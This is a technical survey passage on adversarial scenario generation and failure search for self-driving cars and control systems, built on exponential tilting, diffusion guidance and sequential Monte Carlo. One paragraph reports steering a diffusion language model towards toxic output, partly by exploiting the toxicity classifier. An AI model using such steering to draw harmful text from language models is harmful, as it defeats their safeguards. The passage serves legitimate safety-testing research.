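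p_β(G|s) = p(G|s)·exp(βG) / Z(s)

and leaves the second step as it was. (The paper writes κ for β.) With a negative β, the network more often picks actions that preceded low returns in the data, and with a positive β, actions that preceded high ones. Each of the three returns has its own tilt strength, so a user can make a driver more likely to hit other cars without also making it leave the road.

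In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had already tilted predicted returns, but only towards higher values. They trained a single network on recordings of 41 Atari video games, played by a program at every stage of learning, and wanted the network to reproduce only the expert play. Earlier return-conditioned models, which choose actions to match a given return, needed a user to set the target. Lee and colleagues instead rescaled the returns to span one unit and drew the target from the tilted distribution with β = 10. This multiplies the odds of the best return against the worst by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but returns that are nearly impossible from the current position are still seldom drawn. The network averaged 126% of human performance. Rowe and colleagues added tilting towards lower returns and a separate tilt for each reward.

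Suppose the network predicts a 3% chance of a collision, and a collision lowers the return by one unit. With β = −3, the chance of drawing the collision return becomes

0.03·e³ / (0.03·e³ + 0.97) = 38%.

The same tilt raises a predicted chance of 0.01% only to 0.2%, and a chance of zero stays at zero. A network rarely outputs an exact zero, so a strong enough tilt will eventually draw very low returns. But the network must then choose actions for returns that were very rare in its training data. Rowe and colleagues observed erratic, implausible driving at β = −50 and found that values between −25 and 25 generally worked better.

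These tilt strengths make sense only if CtRL-Sim rescales its returns in a similar way. In the original units, one step of contact lowers the return by 10 points, so β = −10 would multiply the odds of contact by e¹⁰⁰, and stronger tilts would have almost no further effect. But the measured collision rates changed gradually across the whole range of β.

A car can get a low collision return without colliding. Over an eight-second drive of 80 steps, a car that stays 3 metres from its neighbour scores 64 points less than one that always has 15 metres clear. A half-second collision lowers the score by only about 50 to 55 points. A negative tilt therefore makes close following in dense traffic more likely, as well as crashes.

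### Tilting an adversary with and without collision data

Rowe and colleagues used 1,000 recorded scenes of two interacting vehicles to test whether tilted drivers could expose failures. In each scene, one vehicle was the adversary and the other was the car under test. The tested car's planner, the software that decides how it drives, was the base CtRL-Sim model with a positive tilt.

The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the adversary on scenes from an existing attack method. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts with a motion predictor that generates several future paths for one vehicle and gives each a probability. It multiplies each probability by the estimated chance that the path leads to a collision with the tested car. The products form the same tilt as Liu and colleagues' criticalities, but CAT picks the path with the highest product instead of sampling.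 The attacking vehicle follows that path regardless of what the tested car does.

Fine-tuning used 3,577 CAT scenes, about 60% of which contained a collision. Each pass through the data also included an equal number of real scenes. Fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

| Adversary | β | Scenes with a collision | Distance from real driving | Collision speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtRL-Sim, base model | +10 | 8.7% | 10.3 | 8.3 |
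| CtRL-Sim, base model | −10 | 10.0% | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | +50 | 12.8% | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | +10 | 18.5% | 12.6 | 6.1 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | −10 | 33.8% | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| CAT | none | 61.4% | 18.7 | 6.9 |

Changing β from +10 to −10 added 13 collisions per 1,000 scenes with the base model and 153 after fine-tuning. The tilt formula was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the networks had learned. The base model was trained on too few examples of collisions, or of the driving that leads up to them, for the tilt to have much effect.

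Fine-tuning also made the adversary more dangerous when it was meant to be careful. At β = +10, fine-tuning more than doubled the collision rate, and even at β = +50 the rate stayed above the base model's. The fine-tuned model collides this often partly because half of its training scenes came from CAT. Importance weights could remove the effect of the tilt, but the resulting crash rate would be for this artificial mixture of scenes, not for real traffic.

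A second experiment suggests that the base model did produce collisions, but rarely. Rowe and colleagues ran the base model with negative tilts, kept 5,000 scenes with a collision and 5,000 in which a vehicle left the road, and fine-tuned on these and real scenes. The fine-tuned model responded to the tilt about as well as the one trained on CAT scenes. This procedure resembles one round of the cross-entropy method, which also refits a sampler to its own most dangerous runs. Such fine-tuning can make the base model's collisions more common, but it provides no examples of crashes that the base model never produces.

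Many of those collisions may reflect replay errors in the training data rather than human mistakes. When Rowe and colleagues replayed test recordings in their simulator, vehicles were an average of 0.47 metres from their true positions. About 2.8% touched another vehicle and 10.7% touched a road edge. Most of these contacts are probably replay errors, since the dataset consists mainly of ordinary driving. The same replay procedure produced the low returns in the training data. The untilted base model had a collision rate of 5.8%, about twice that of the replays, and setting β = +10 for all three returns reduced it only to 5.3%. A negative tilt makes errors of this kind more common, along with any real dangerous driving.

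### How realistic the attacks are

CAT caused by far the most collisions, but its vehicles can't respond to the car they are attacking. If the tested car brakes early, a CAT vehicle may continue on a path that no longer makes sense, whereas a CtRL-Sim driver chooses a new action every tenth of a second.

The realism measures in the table support CtRL-Sim less clearly. The distance from real driving is 100 times the Jensen–Shannon distance between two histograms, which is the square root of the mean of their KL divergences from their average. Rowe and colleagues averaged it over speed, turning speed, acceleration and the distance to the nearest vehicle. The fine-tuned model at β = −10 scored 17.4, only slightly better than CAT's 18.7, and it had about half as many collisions as CAT. The measure also compares attacks with ordinary driving, so it penalises an aggressive driver even if real aggressive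 drivers behave the same way. Rowe and colleagues treat lower collision speeds as more realistic, and on this measure the fine-tuned models did better than CAT but the base model did worse.

They also asked 24 people to watch pairs of videos with the same starting conditions and choose the one in which the adversary drove more like a human. The viewers favored CtRL-Sim in 123 of the 271 pairs and CAT in 69, with 79 ties. The preference is fairly clear, though the researchers say a pilot study was more conclusive. Some of it may reflect how often each method's adversary attacks, since a driver that causes fewer crashes can more easily pass for a human.

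The timing of a tilt also matters. Rowe and colleagues applied β = −10 to the fine-tuned model for either the whole eight seconds or only the last four. Collisions occurred in 14.5% of drives with no tilt, 18.2% with the late tilt and 28.9% with the full tilt. For the goal reward, the late tilt was almost as effective as the full one, lowering the success rate from 69.0% to 64.1%, compared with 63.1% for the full tilt. A vehicle can miss its destination by changing direction late, but to collide it often has to be in the right place several seconds earlier.

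### A shorter view of the future

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger effect in *Scenario Dreamer* without any collision fine-tuning. Their simulator generates new streets and starting positions with a diffusion model, and a retrained version of CtRL-Sim then drives the vehicles. In this version, the return covers only the next two seconds, and only collisions with the tested car lower it. Drivers also no longer receive the recorded destination as a goal.

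Collisions have a larger relative effect on the shorter return. Over 20 steps, the bonus for keeping a distance can change the return by at most 20 points, while a half-second collision still lowers it by 50. Rowe and colleagues report that the two-second return gave better control than the full return.

In 1,000 Waymo scenes, the tested car used a simple rule-based planner that follows the centre of its lane. It collided in 4.9% of cases when the other drivers were tilted towards good driving (β = +10), and in 11.9% when they were tilted towards bad driving (β = −50). Most measures of realism hardly changed. The distance from real driving went from 4.1 to 4.2 for speed, from 0.1 to 0.2 for turning speed and from 1.3 to 1.5 for the gap to the nearest vehicle. For acceleration it rose from 20.1 to 26.1, so the negative tilt mainly affected how drivers braked and accelerated. Collisions among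 the other vehicles also increased, from 6.2% to 10.9%, even though these don't lower the return. The tilted drivers had become more careless in general, not only towards the tested car.

The two studies used different planners, rewards and tilt strengths, so comparing them doesn't show which change improved control. The tilt also had only a modest effect on a planner trained by reinforcement learning. On generated routes of 100 metres, that planner's collision rate rose from 52.8% to 59.0% when the other drivers switched from a positive to a negative tilt. Lengthening the routes from 55 to 100 metres raised it more, from 33.8% to 52.8%.

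### When tilting each step equals tilting the whole drive

CtRL-Sim tilts a prediction at every step, while Sinha and colleagues' ladder tilts whole simulated scenes. The two methods give the same distribution under certain conditions.

Write Z(s) for the average of exp(βG) over untilted drives that start from situation s, and Z(s,a) for the same average when the first action is a. CtRL-Sim chooses action a with probability

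Σ_G p(G|s)·exp(βG)·p(a|s,G) / Z(s).

Since p(G|s)·p(a|s,G) = p(a|s)·p(G|s,a), this equals

p(a|s)·Z(s,a)/Z(s).

If the next situation s′ follows with certainty from s and a, then Z(s,a) = exp(βr)·Z(s′), where r is the reward for that step. When the step probabilities are multiplied along a drive, each Z(s′) cancels against the denominator of the following step. What remains is

p(drive)·exp(βG) / Z(s₁),

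where s₁ is the starting situation. This is exactly the tilted distribution over whole drives, provided that the network's predictions are accurate.

The cancellation fails if the next situation is random. Tilting the whole drive would then also reweight the probability of each s′ in proportion to Z(s′), but the simulator keeps the original probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the resulting behaviour suits only an agent that can partly control the environment as well as its own actions.

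The physics in CtRL-Sim is deterministic, but a driver chooses only its own action, and the next situation also depends on the other vehicles. The planner under test samples its actions at random. Vehicles that follow a recording have a fixed future, but the tilted driver has no information about it, so their behaviour is also random from its perspective.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the problem. Two actions are equally common in the data. The first returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second returns 6 or 4, also with equal probability. The first averages 0 and the second 5, but a model conditioned on the highest return in the data will always choose the first.

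An exponential tilt has the same weakness. At β = 1 the tilted driver chooses the first action 98% of the time. Tilting the whole drive would also make the lucky result almost certain, and the average return would be 9.9. In the simulator, where luck is not tilted, the average is only 0.1, worse than the untilted driver's 2.5. At β = −1 the tilted driver again chooses the first action almost every time. Tilting the whole drive would give an average close to −10, but the average in the simulator is 0.

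For small β, the reason is visible in the expansion

log Z(s,a) ≈ βμ + β²σ²/2,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the return after action a. The second term is positive for either sign of β, so both tilts favour actions with unpredictable results. A driver tilted towards safety may attempt a manoeuvre that works only if others give way. One tilted towards danger may cut in front of a car in a way that causes a crash only if that car fails to brake, and so cause fewer crashes than the tilt implies. This could be another reason for the base model's weak response in the adversary test, but the experiment can't separate it from the shortage of collisions.

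Paster, McIlraith and Ba proved a related result in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) for models that are given a target return. With unlimited data, such a model reliably reaches its target only if knowing the outcome in advance wouldn't change how likely each next situation is. In their gambling task, a safe action always gave a reward of 1, yet a return-conditioned model averaged −0.02. They corrected this by grouping recordings by behaviour and replacing each return with its group's average, which removes the effect of luck. The corrected model scored 1.0 on the gambling task, and its Connect Four score rose from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

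Levine solves this by tilting only the actions and keeping the environment's probabilities fixed. This replaces the logarithm of the average of Z(s′) with the average of a logarithm. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, this method chooses the second action 99.3% of the time at β = 1 and the first action 99.3% of the time at β = −1, as a user would want. However, the model must learn the average outcome of each action, not only the returns that appear in individual recordings.

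Because CtRL-Sim doesn't alter the environment, its tilted drives do have exact importance weights. With one tilted return, a drive's weight is the product over its steps of Z(s)·exp(−βG), where G is the return drawn at that step. Z(s) is easy to compute because the network divides returns into 350 bins. But the product varies far too much to be useful, as it does on long trips with many altered choices. With the earlier predicted collision risk of 3% and β = −3, the average squared weight is about 1.53 for one step and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for 80 steps.

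### Three returns drawn separately

CtRL-Sim also assumes that the three returns are independent given the situation, and draws each one separately. Real outcomes are linked, because a driver who crashes will usually not reach the destination.

For example, suppose that 90% of drives reach the goal, 3% end in a collision and none do both. If β = −3 applies only to the collision return, 38% of draws contain a collision. The goal return is drawn separately and still indicates success 90% of the time, so about 34% of draws combine a collision with an arrival, which never happens in the data. The network then has to find an action that fits two incompatible outcomes. Tilting the joint distribution would instead have lowered the share of arrivals to 57%. Rowe and colleagues partly avoided incompatible draws by also tilting the goal return downwards when they generated their own collision scenes.

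### Adjusting danger by blending two networks

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, control the strength of an attack without tilting a return. Their system, SAGE, fine-tunes two copies of a motion predictor on pairs of trajectories, one labelled as better than the other. For one copy the label depends mainly on how likely the trajectory is to cause a collision, and for the other mainly on how realistic it is. In both cases, a trajectory that obeys the map always beats one that doesn't. The user then sets a number λ between 0 and 1, and SAGE builds a new network whose parameters are

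(1 − λ)·(parameters of the realistic copy) + λ·(parameters of the adversarial copy).

This network proposes several trajectories, and SAGE selects the best according to a reward that also reflects the user's preference.

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE and CAT against a car that replayed its recorded path and against a trained driver that could react. The penalties in the table come from the test with the replayed car, and lower values are better.

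| Method | Success against replayed car | Success against reacting driver | Unrealistic behaviour | Crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, halfway | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most adversarial | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |

Against the reacting driver, SAGE caused almost as many collisions as CAT, with far lower penalties. Its training discourages unrealistic behaviour and forbids map violations, so it should have some advantage on these measures. SAGE did slightly worse than CAT on a measure that its training doesn't target directly, the difference between the distributions of simulated and recorded speeds (8.1 for SAGE, 7.2 for CAT).

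The halfway setting tripled the success rate against the replayed car but barely changed it against the reacting driver. A user who tuned the strength on replayed traffic would therefore get much weaker attacks than expected in an interactive test. CtRL-Sim's β doesn't correspond to a fixed crash rate either, but its base distribution and the tilt applied to each return are known. SAGE blends parameters and then selects one of several candidates, so neither the probability of the final trajectory nor its importance weight has a simple formula.

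Weights matter less when the purpose is training. Nie and colleagues trained driving policies on different kinds of scenes, then tested them on CAT's attack scenes. Policies trained on recordings alone crashed in 45% of the attack scenes, compared with 31% for those trained with SAGE and 30% for those trained with CAT.

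## Steering a diffusion model towards failures

CtRL-Sim tilts one driver's decisions at a time. A diffusion model can generate a whole test case at once, such as the paths of all vehicles in a scene, and guidance can steer that case towards failure during generation. This can find failures with only a few runs of the real simulator. However, the guided samples only approximately follow the tilted distribution, so they don't show how often failures happen.

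*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses guidance to generate attacks on the planners of self-driving cars. Its diffusion model produces six seconds of traffic. A second network predicts a reward that is high for collisions with the tested car and low for collisions among the other vehicles, and each denoising step moves in the direction that raises the predicted reward. Attacking a new planner requires adjusting only this second network, using a small number of trial drives. But the last stage of training penalised collisions in the generated traffic, which made them rarer before guidance was applied. Without guidance, the model had a vehicle collision rate of just 0.02%.

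In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) treat guidance explicitly as an exponential tilt and work out when it makes failures more common. They apply this guidance to the falsification of control systems.

### From a learned score to a real failure

A test case in DIFFTILT pairs an input x, such as 50 seconds of throttle and brake signals, with the trace y that the system produces in response, such as its speed and gear. The diffusion model learns inputs and traces together from simulated examples. It has one network for inputs and one for traces, and each also uses the other's data. Training takes less than four hours on one GPU, and the same model then works for every safety requirement for that system.

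The search needs a measure of how close a trace came to breaking a requirement. This is the robustness R, which is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement with some margin, and zero or negative if it fails. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 4, 8 or 16 unguided pairs from the diffusion model and run the true simulator on their inputs. Stop if one of them fails.
2. Train a neural network S to predict −R, in units of the standard deviation of the results so far.
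3. Generate several new pairs, using the gradient of S to guide the denoising.
4. Select one of them with probability proportional to exp(βS), and run the true simulator on its input.
5. Stop if it fails. Otherwise add the result to the data, retrain S and return to step 3.

The simulator receives only the input, so any failure it produces is genuine even if the diffusion model predicted the wrong trace. The predicted trace supplies a gradient by linking the score to the input inside the learned model, which lets the method work with simulators that provide no gradients.

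Khandait and colleagues also give a statistical reason for modelling inputs and traces together. Suppose 1% of inputs are dangerous and a dangerous input leads to failure 1% of the time, so the failure probability is one in 10,000. A method that only chooses inputs can raise this to 1% at most. Tilting the joint distribution of inputs and traces can favour both dangerous inputs and traces that fail, so it is not bound by this limit.

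This advantage exists only inside the model. If the system behaves randomly, the simulator draws a fresh trace for the chosen input, which again fails 1% of the time. Tilted drivers have the same problem when their failures depend on random outcomes that the simulator doesn't reproduce. If the system is deterministic, as in all the paper's tests, the input determines the trace, and Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting the pair is then the same as tilting the input alone. The practical benefit of the joint model is therefore the gradient.

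### When a tilt makes failures more common

Let P be the failure probability under the base distribution, M_F the average of exp(βS) over failures, and M_N its average over non-failures. The failure probability under the tilted distribution is

P·M_F / (P·M_F + (1 − P)·M_N).

The tilt multiplies the odds of failure by M_F/M_N, so it makes failures more common exactly when M_F is greater than M_N.

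Tilting can make failures less likely even when they have a higher average score than non-failures. Suppose that every failure scores 1, while 90% of non-failures score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Failures then average 1 and non-failures 0.2. At β = 1, the tilt raises the odds of failure by a factor of 1.7. At β = 3, M_F is 20 and M_N is 41, so the tilt roughly halves the odds. The tilt lowers the odds whenever β is above log 9, or about 2.2, because it then gives so much weight to the few high-scoring non-failures.

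Khandait and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. If, for every threshold, failures are at least as likely as non-failures to score above it, then every positive β raises the failure probability, or leaves it unchanged if the two groups have identical score distributions. The example doesn't meet this condition because 10% of non-failures score above 1.5 and no failures do.

They prove a stronger result for scores that separate the two groups. If the lowest score of any failure exceeds the highest score of any non-failure by a margin m, the tilted failure probability is at least

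1 / (1 + ((1 − P)/P)·exp(−βm)).

For P = 1/10,000 and m = 1, this guarantees a failure rate of 50% at β = log 9,999 ≈ 9.2 and 99% at β ≈ 13.8.

The paper states this result correctly in Proposition 3 but incorrectly in Corollary 1, which defines m as the gap between the lowest failure score and the lowest non-failure score. With that definition, the example above has a margin of 1, so the corollary implies that the failure probability approaches one as β grows, when it actually approaches zero. Corollary 2 contains the same error. An earlier assumption, meant to link high scores to failure, has its inequality reversed, but the proofs of the main results don't use it.

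In practice the margin will often be zero. Even if S equalled −R exactly, a trace that barely failed and one that barely passed would have almost the same score. The bound then guarantees only P, the probability before tilting. The threshold condition still holds for such a score, so the tilt helps, but we can't tell from the theory by how much. S is also approximate, because DIFFTILT learns it from a few dozen simulations at most on two of its three test systems.

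### Results on three systems

Khandait and colleagues used three systems to compare DIFFTILT with FReaK, an existing method that approximates each system with a linear model and solves an optimisation problem for each requirement. The first two systems, an automatic transmission and a line of five cars following one another, come from a standard competition for falsification tools. The third is a tractor with a trailer that has to reach a target position.

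The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. DIFFTILT started with 16 unguided simulations, which count towards the average. It could then run up to 30 more on the first two systems and 200 more on the third.

| Requirement or scenario | FReaK | DIFFTILT, 500 training examples | DIFFTILT, 4,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
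| Transmission: speed stays below 120 mph (AT1) | 10 (4.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Transmission: second gear held for 2.5 s | 10 (1.3) | 10 (6.7) | 10 (3.5) |
| Transmission: third gear held for 2.5 s | 10 (1.1) | 0 | 10 (12.1) |
| Cars: last gap regularly stays wide for 5 s (CC4) | 10 (176.7) | 2 (27.4) | 3 (25.3) |
| Cars: all gaps stay above 7.5 units (CCx) | 10 (110.5) | 6 (22.1) | 10 (18.1) |
| Tractor: no obstacles, loose tolerances | 8 (98.1) | 10 (46.7) | 10 (19.8) |
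| Tractor: no obstacles, tight tolerances | 1 (133) | 0 | 10 (30.9) |
| Tractor: one obstacle | 3 (120.7) | 5 (69.8) | 10 (37.7) |
| Tractor: wide parking space | 10 (26.8) | 2 (110) | 10 (56.3) |
| Tractor: narrow parking space | 10 (50.8) | 1 (129) | 10 (46.6) |
| Tractor: scattered obstacles | 1 (110) | 0 | 10 (44.9) |

FReaK did clearly better than DIFFTILT on the transmission. It broke all ten requirements in every run, averaging fewer than nine simulations for each. DIFFTILT never broke three of them: the 120 mph limit, and the rules that first and fourth gear must stay engaged for at least 2.5 seconds. Khandait and colleagues say that most tools fail on the speed limit when the input signals have to be smooth. They attribute the failures on the gear rules to the robustness measure. Gears change in whole steps, so many different inputs have the same robustness and the gradient gives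 no direction.

DIFFTILT did break the rules for second and third gear, but not necessarily because of guidance. With 4,000 training examples, it needed only 3.5 simulations on average for second gear, which means at least nine of the ten runs ended within the first, unguided batch. The paper doesn't compare DIFFTILT with unguided samples from the same model, so it's hard to tell how much the tilt helped.

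The CCx results provide some indirect evidence that guided samples are better than unguided ones. When DIFFTILT began with 4 unguided simulations instead of 16, its average fell from 18.1 to 10.3. Starting guidance earlier would have made no difference if guided samples were no better.

CC4 is harder to judge, because the averages cover only successful runs and DIFFTILT had to stop after at most 46 simulations. With an initial batch of 4, it succeeded in three of ten runs, after an average of 14.7 simulations. Counting the seven failed runs of 34 simulations each, it used about 94 simulations per failure found. That is still about half of FReaK's 177, though a user might have to restart the search several times.

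These counts exclude the 4,000 examples used to train the diffusion model. FReaK needed about 348 simulations to break all six car-following requirements once, less than a tenth of that number. Khandait and colleagues argue that training is worthwhile if the model is reused for many requirements. But a tester with 4,000 stored traces could first check each new requirement against them, without running more simulations. A failure with a probability of one in a thousand would have about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in those traces.

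The strongest evidence for DIFFTILT comes from the tractor tests. The requirement in these tests is that the vehicle never reaches its target, so a failure is a successful manoeuvre. With 4,000 examples, DIFFTILT succeeded in all 60 runs, while FReaK rarely did when obstacles were scattered or the tolerances were tight. In the two parking scenarios, where the walls leave few possible paths, FReaK did about as well. DIFFTILT also had a richer score, which included penalties along the whole path, while FReaK could use only a formula for reaching the target. Khandait and colleagues credit part of DIFFTILT's advantage to this difference.

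The amount of training data made a large difference throughout. At the same tilt strength, DIFFTILT found no failures in two of the tractor scenarios when trained on 500 examples, but found one in every run when trained on 4,000. Finding a failure clearly depended on how well the diffusion model covered the system's possible behaviour. The paper argues that the model doesn't need to represent the system accurately, but this is true only for confirming a failure, which the simulator does.

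### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

DIFFTILT used β = 10 for the tractor, 20 for the transmission and 100 for the cars, chosen by trying a few values. These values would be extreme in an exact tilt, where at β = 20, raising the score by one unit (about one standard deviation) would multiply the odds of a test case by 485 million. β doesn't have that meaning in guidance, which is a different operation.

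As noted earlier, an exact tilt adds to each denoising step the gradient of

log E[exp(βS(finished output)) | current noisy version].

DIFFTILT uses the usual shortcut, which is β times the gradient of S at the denoised estimate, the average of everything the noisy version might become. The shortcut is accurate near the end of denoising, when little uncertainty remains. Early on it can be far off, partly because an average of plausible outputs may not itself be plausible. For example, if a car could pass a parked van on the left or on the right, the average of the two paths goes straight through the van and is scored as a crash, even though both paths avoid it.

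Even without separate possibilities, the shortcut gets the strength wrong. Suppose that, given the noisy version, the finished output z is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, and that the score is S = −(z − a)²/2, which is highest at a. Then

E[exp(βS)] = (1 + βv)^(−1/2)·exp(−β(μ − a)² / (2(1 + βv))).

The gradient of the logarithm with respect to μ is −(μ − a)·β/(1 + βv), so the correct guidance strength is β/(1 + βv). The shortcut gives −(μ − a)·β, which has strength β. With β = 100 and v = 0.5, the correct strength is about 2, so the shortcut's guidance is 51 times as strong as it should be. The correct strength rises to 50 at v = 0.01 and reaches 100 only when no uncertainty remains. DIFFTILT also scales its guidance by a factor that can change from step to step, but this factor would have to include 1/(1 + βv) to fix the error.

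Later steps can correct some of the error. If the base distribution is a standard normal and the denoising steps are very small, the shortcut at β = 100 leaves the mean of the final samples almost exactly right, but their variance is (1 − exp(−2β))/(2β), or 0.0050, about half the true tilt's 0.0099. The error is harder to correct when there are several separate kinds of outcome, because the early steps largely determine which kind a sample becomes.

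*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) shows that the error from scoring the denoised estimate comes from the part of the score that is nonlinear over the possible outputs, so it tends to grow with the noise. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single guided step at high noise raised a measure of human preference less than half as much as one at low noise. To reduce the error, Kim takes one denoising step ahead, evaluates a learned score there, where less noise remains, and carries its gradient back to the current state. In a two-dimensional test, this method came closer to the true distribution than three others.

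But VaLoP, like most guidance methods, estimates the average score of the finished output, which matches the correct expression only for small β. In the normal example, the average score is −((μ − a)² + v)/2, which has the same gradient as the shortcut. Guidance based on even a perfect estimate of the average score would therefore be 51 times too strong at β = 100.

DIFFTILT's selection step adds another distortion. If the generated candidates already followed the tilted distribution, choosing among many of them in proportion to exp(βS) would approximate p(x)·exp(2βS(x)), a tilt twice as strong. In the normal example, using the shortcut and then selecting would leave the samples about as narrowly spread as an exact tilt with β = 299. These distortions matter for estimating probabilities or building a varied test suite, but not much for falsification.

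### Correcting guidance by resampling

*A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that adding a reward gradient to the denoising steps doesn't, in general, produce the intended tilted distributions. The usual correction is sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising samples and drops the rest. It works like the ladder of tilts used for rockets and racing cars, with stages of denoising in place of successive tilts.

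Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering, after a formula that links random paths to weighted averages. It starts with k samples of pure noise, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. Denoise every particle for a number of steps, with or without guidance.
2. Estimate the score that each particle will have when finished, and give it the weight exp(β·(new estimate − previous estimate)).
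3. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

The last round uses the true score of the finished output. Over a whole run, the product of a particle's weights is exp(βS), apart from a factor from the estimate made on pure noise, which is nearly the same for all particles. If step 1 uses guidance, each weight is also multiplied by the probability of the particle's step without guidance divided by its probability with guidance. This importance weight corrects the errors described above.

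As k grows, the particles converge to the tilted distribution even if the intermediate estimates are poor, though poor estimates increase the number of particles needed. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that without intermediate weights, the reward has no effect until the last step, so the method amounts to generating k ordinary samples and choosing among them. Multiplying the average weights from each round also gives an estimate of Z(β), which guidance alone doesn't provide.

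The estimates in step 2 can come from scoring the denoised estimate, from a network trained on noisy examples, or from several quick completions of each particle. With completions, the estimate is the logarithm of the average of exp(S), which matches the correct guidance expression only when β = 1. The tilt strength is applied afterwards, in the weight.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method by steering a diffusion language model towards toxic text, which it ordinarily produced 0.3% of the time. Taking the best of eight ordinary samples raised the rate to 3.7%. Steering eight particles raised it to 53.4% with four completions per estimate, and to 64.7% with sixteen. A separate classifier, not used for steering, classified only 51.7% of the text from the sixteen-completion runs as toxic, so some of the apparent gain came from exploiting the first classifier. On another model, gradient guidance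 produced toxic text 22.3% of the time. Steering with eight particles produced it 25.0% of the time, or 39.0% with a trained estimator, and the steered text was much more fluent than the guided text.

Steering can require only modest computation. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating one ordinary image took 2.4 seconds, steering with four particles took 8.1, and gradient guidance took 20. Steering also had a higher human-preference score than guidance, 0.90 against 0.67. However, choosing the best of four ordinary images scored 0.74, compared with 0.19 for a single image. Combining steering with guidance gave the highest score, 1.29, but took 55 seconds.

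These results show that resampling is a good way to search for high scores, but they don't show that the samples follow the tilted distribution. Singhal and colleagues used β = 10 with a score that ranges from −2 to 2, so the intended tilt multiplies the odds of the best images relative to the worst by e⁴⁰. Four particles cannot represent such a distribution. They also kept only the highest-scoring particle for text quality and the main image scores.

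Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, checked the distribution more directly. They derive the weights that a guided diffusion process needs in order to match its target at every stage. One of their targets combines two models with densities q₁ and q₂:

q₁(x)^(1−β)·q₂(x)^β = q₁(x)·exp(β·log(q₂(x)/q₁(x))).

This is an exponential tilt of q₁ with the log-ratio of the two densities as the score. Image generators use it to follow a text prompt more closely, with q₂ as the model that receives the prompt and q₁ as the one that doesn't. The logarithm of each particle's weight changes at a rate proportional to β(β − 1) times the squared difference between the gradients of the two models' log densities. The rate is zero at β = 0 or 1, where the process is one of the original models. At other values of β, guidance without weights generally doesn't sample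 from the tilted distribution.

Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on a system of 13 particles with a known reference distribution. They trained a model at one temperature and sampled at a lower one, which amounts to tilting by the log density. The correction reduced the error in the distribution of distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048. Most of the comparisons favoured the correction, but with a different denoising scheme it made one of the energy measures slightly worse, from 6.5 to 7.0.

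When the method was used to generate images, the corrected samples were almost identical even in large batches, because a few particles had nearly all the weight. A tester would in effect find only one failure in such a batch. Because of this duplication, Skreta and colleagues ran 64 particles to produce a single image, and 1,024 to produce 16. The share of images that matched a difficult prompt rose from 16% to 27%, though they tested only eight prompts. They obtained more variety by shrinking the weights and resampling during only part of the process, but the method then no longer targets the intended distribution exactly.

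The difficulty increases with the strength of the tilt. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that if the target is far from the base distribution, many particles start in low-reward regions, and the weights correct this only afterwards. Resampling only copies existing particles, so it cannot add one that is heading for a failure if none already is. The copies diverge only through the noise added in the remaining steps, so resampling late in the process adds little variety.

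*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts Feynman–Kac steering to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* derives the weights for almost any combination of several diffusion models, with an optional tilt. *Multifidelity Computer Model Emulation Via Diffusion Model Steering and Targeted Maximum Likelihood* (2026) uses Feynman–Kac steering to tilt a diffusion model that stands in for a computationally demanding scientific simulation, which avoids retraining the model for each tilt. DIFFTILT already generates several candidates in each round, so it could resample them during denoising without extra runs of the true simulator.

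### A failure without a frequency

DIFFTILT stops at the first failure and returns the input that caused it. It cannot assign a probability to that input, because the score changes after every simulation, and because guidance and selection together sample from a distribution with no known density. Without that density, it has no importance weights to correct for the search.

If the score were fixed, sequential Monte Carlo could in principle fill this gap, because its estimate of Z(β) would supply the usual importance weight for each tilted sample. But we would have to run the true simulator on many of the samples to determine which are failures, and DIFFTILT is attractive mainly because it runs the simulator so rarely. Using the predicted traces instead would give the failure rate of the learned model, not of the system. The training inputs were also sampled at random, so even a perfect calculation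 for the transmission would give the failure rate for random throttle and brake signals, which could be very different from the rate in ordinary driving.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. In the transmission test, DIFFTILT ran 2,360 simulations across all its settings and never found a way to exceed 120 mph. FReaK found one in every run, after an average of about five simulations.

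## Rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model is easier to study than traffic in one respect, because the model under test is itself the base distribution for a given prompt. It assigns an exact probability to every answer, so importance weights can recover the true frequency of a rare answer without a learned imitation of the real system. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and the judge used to classify answers as harmful.

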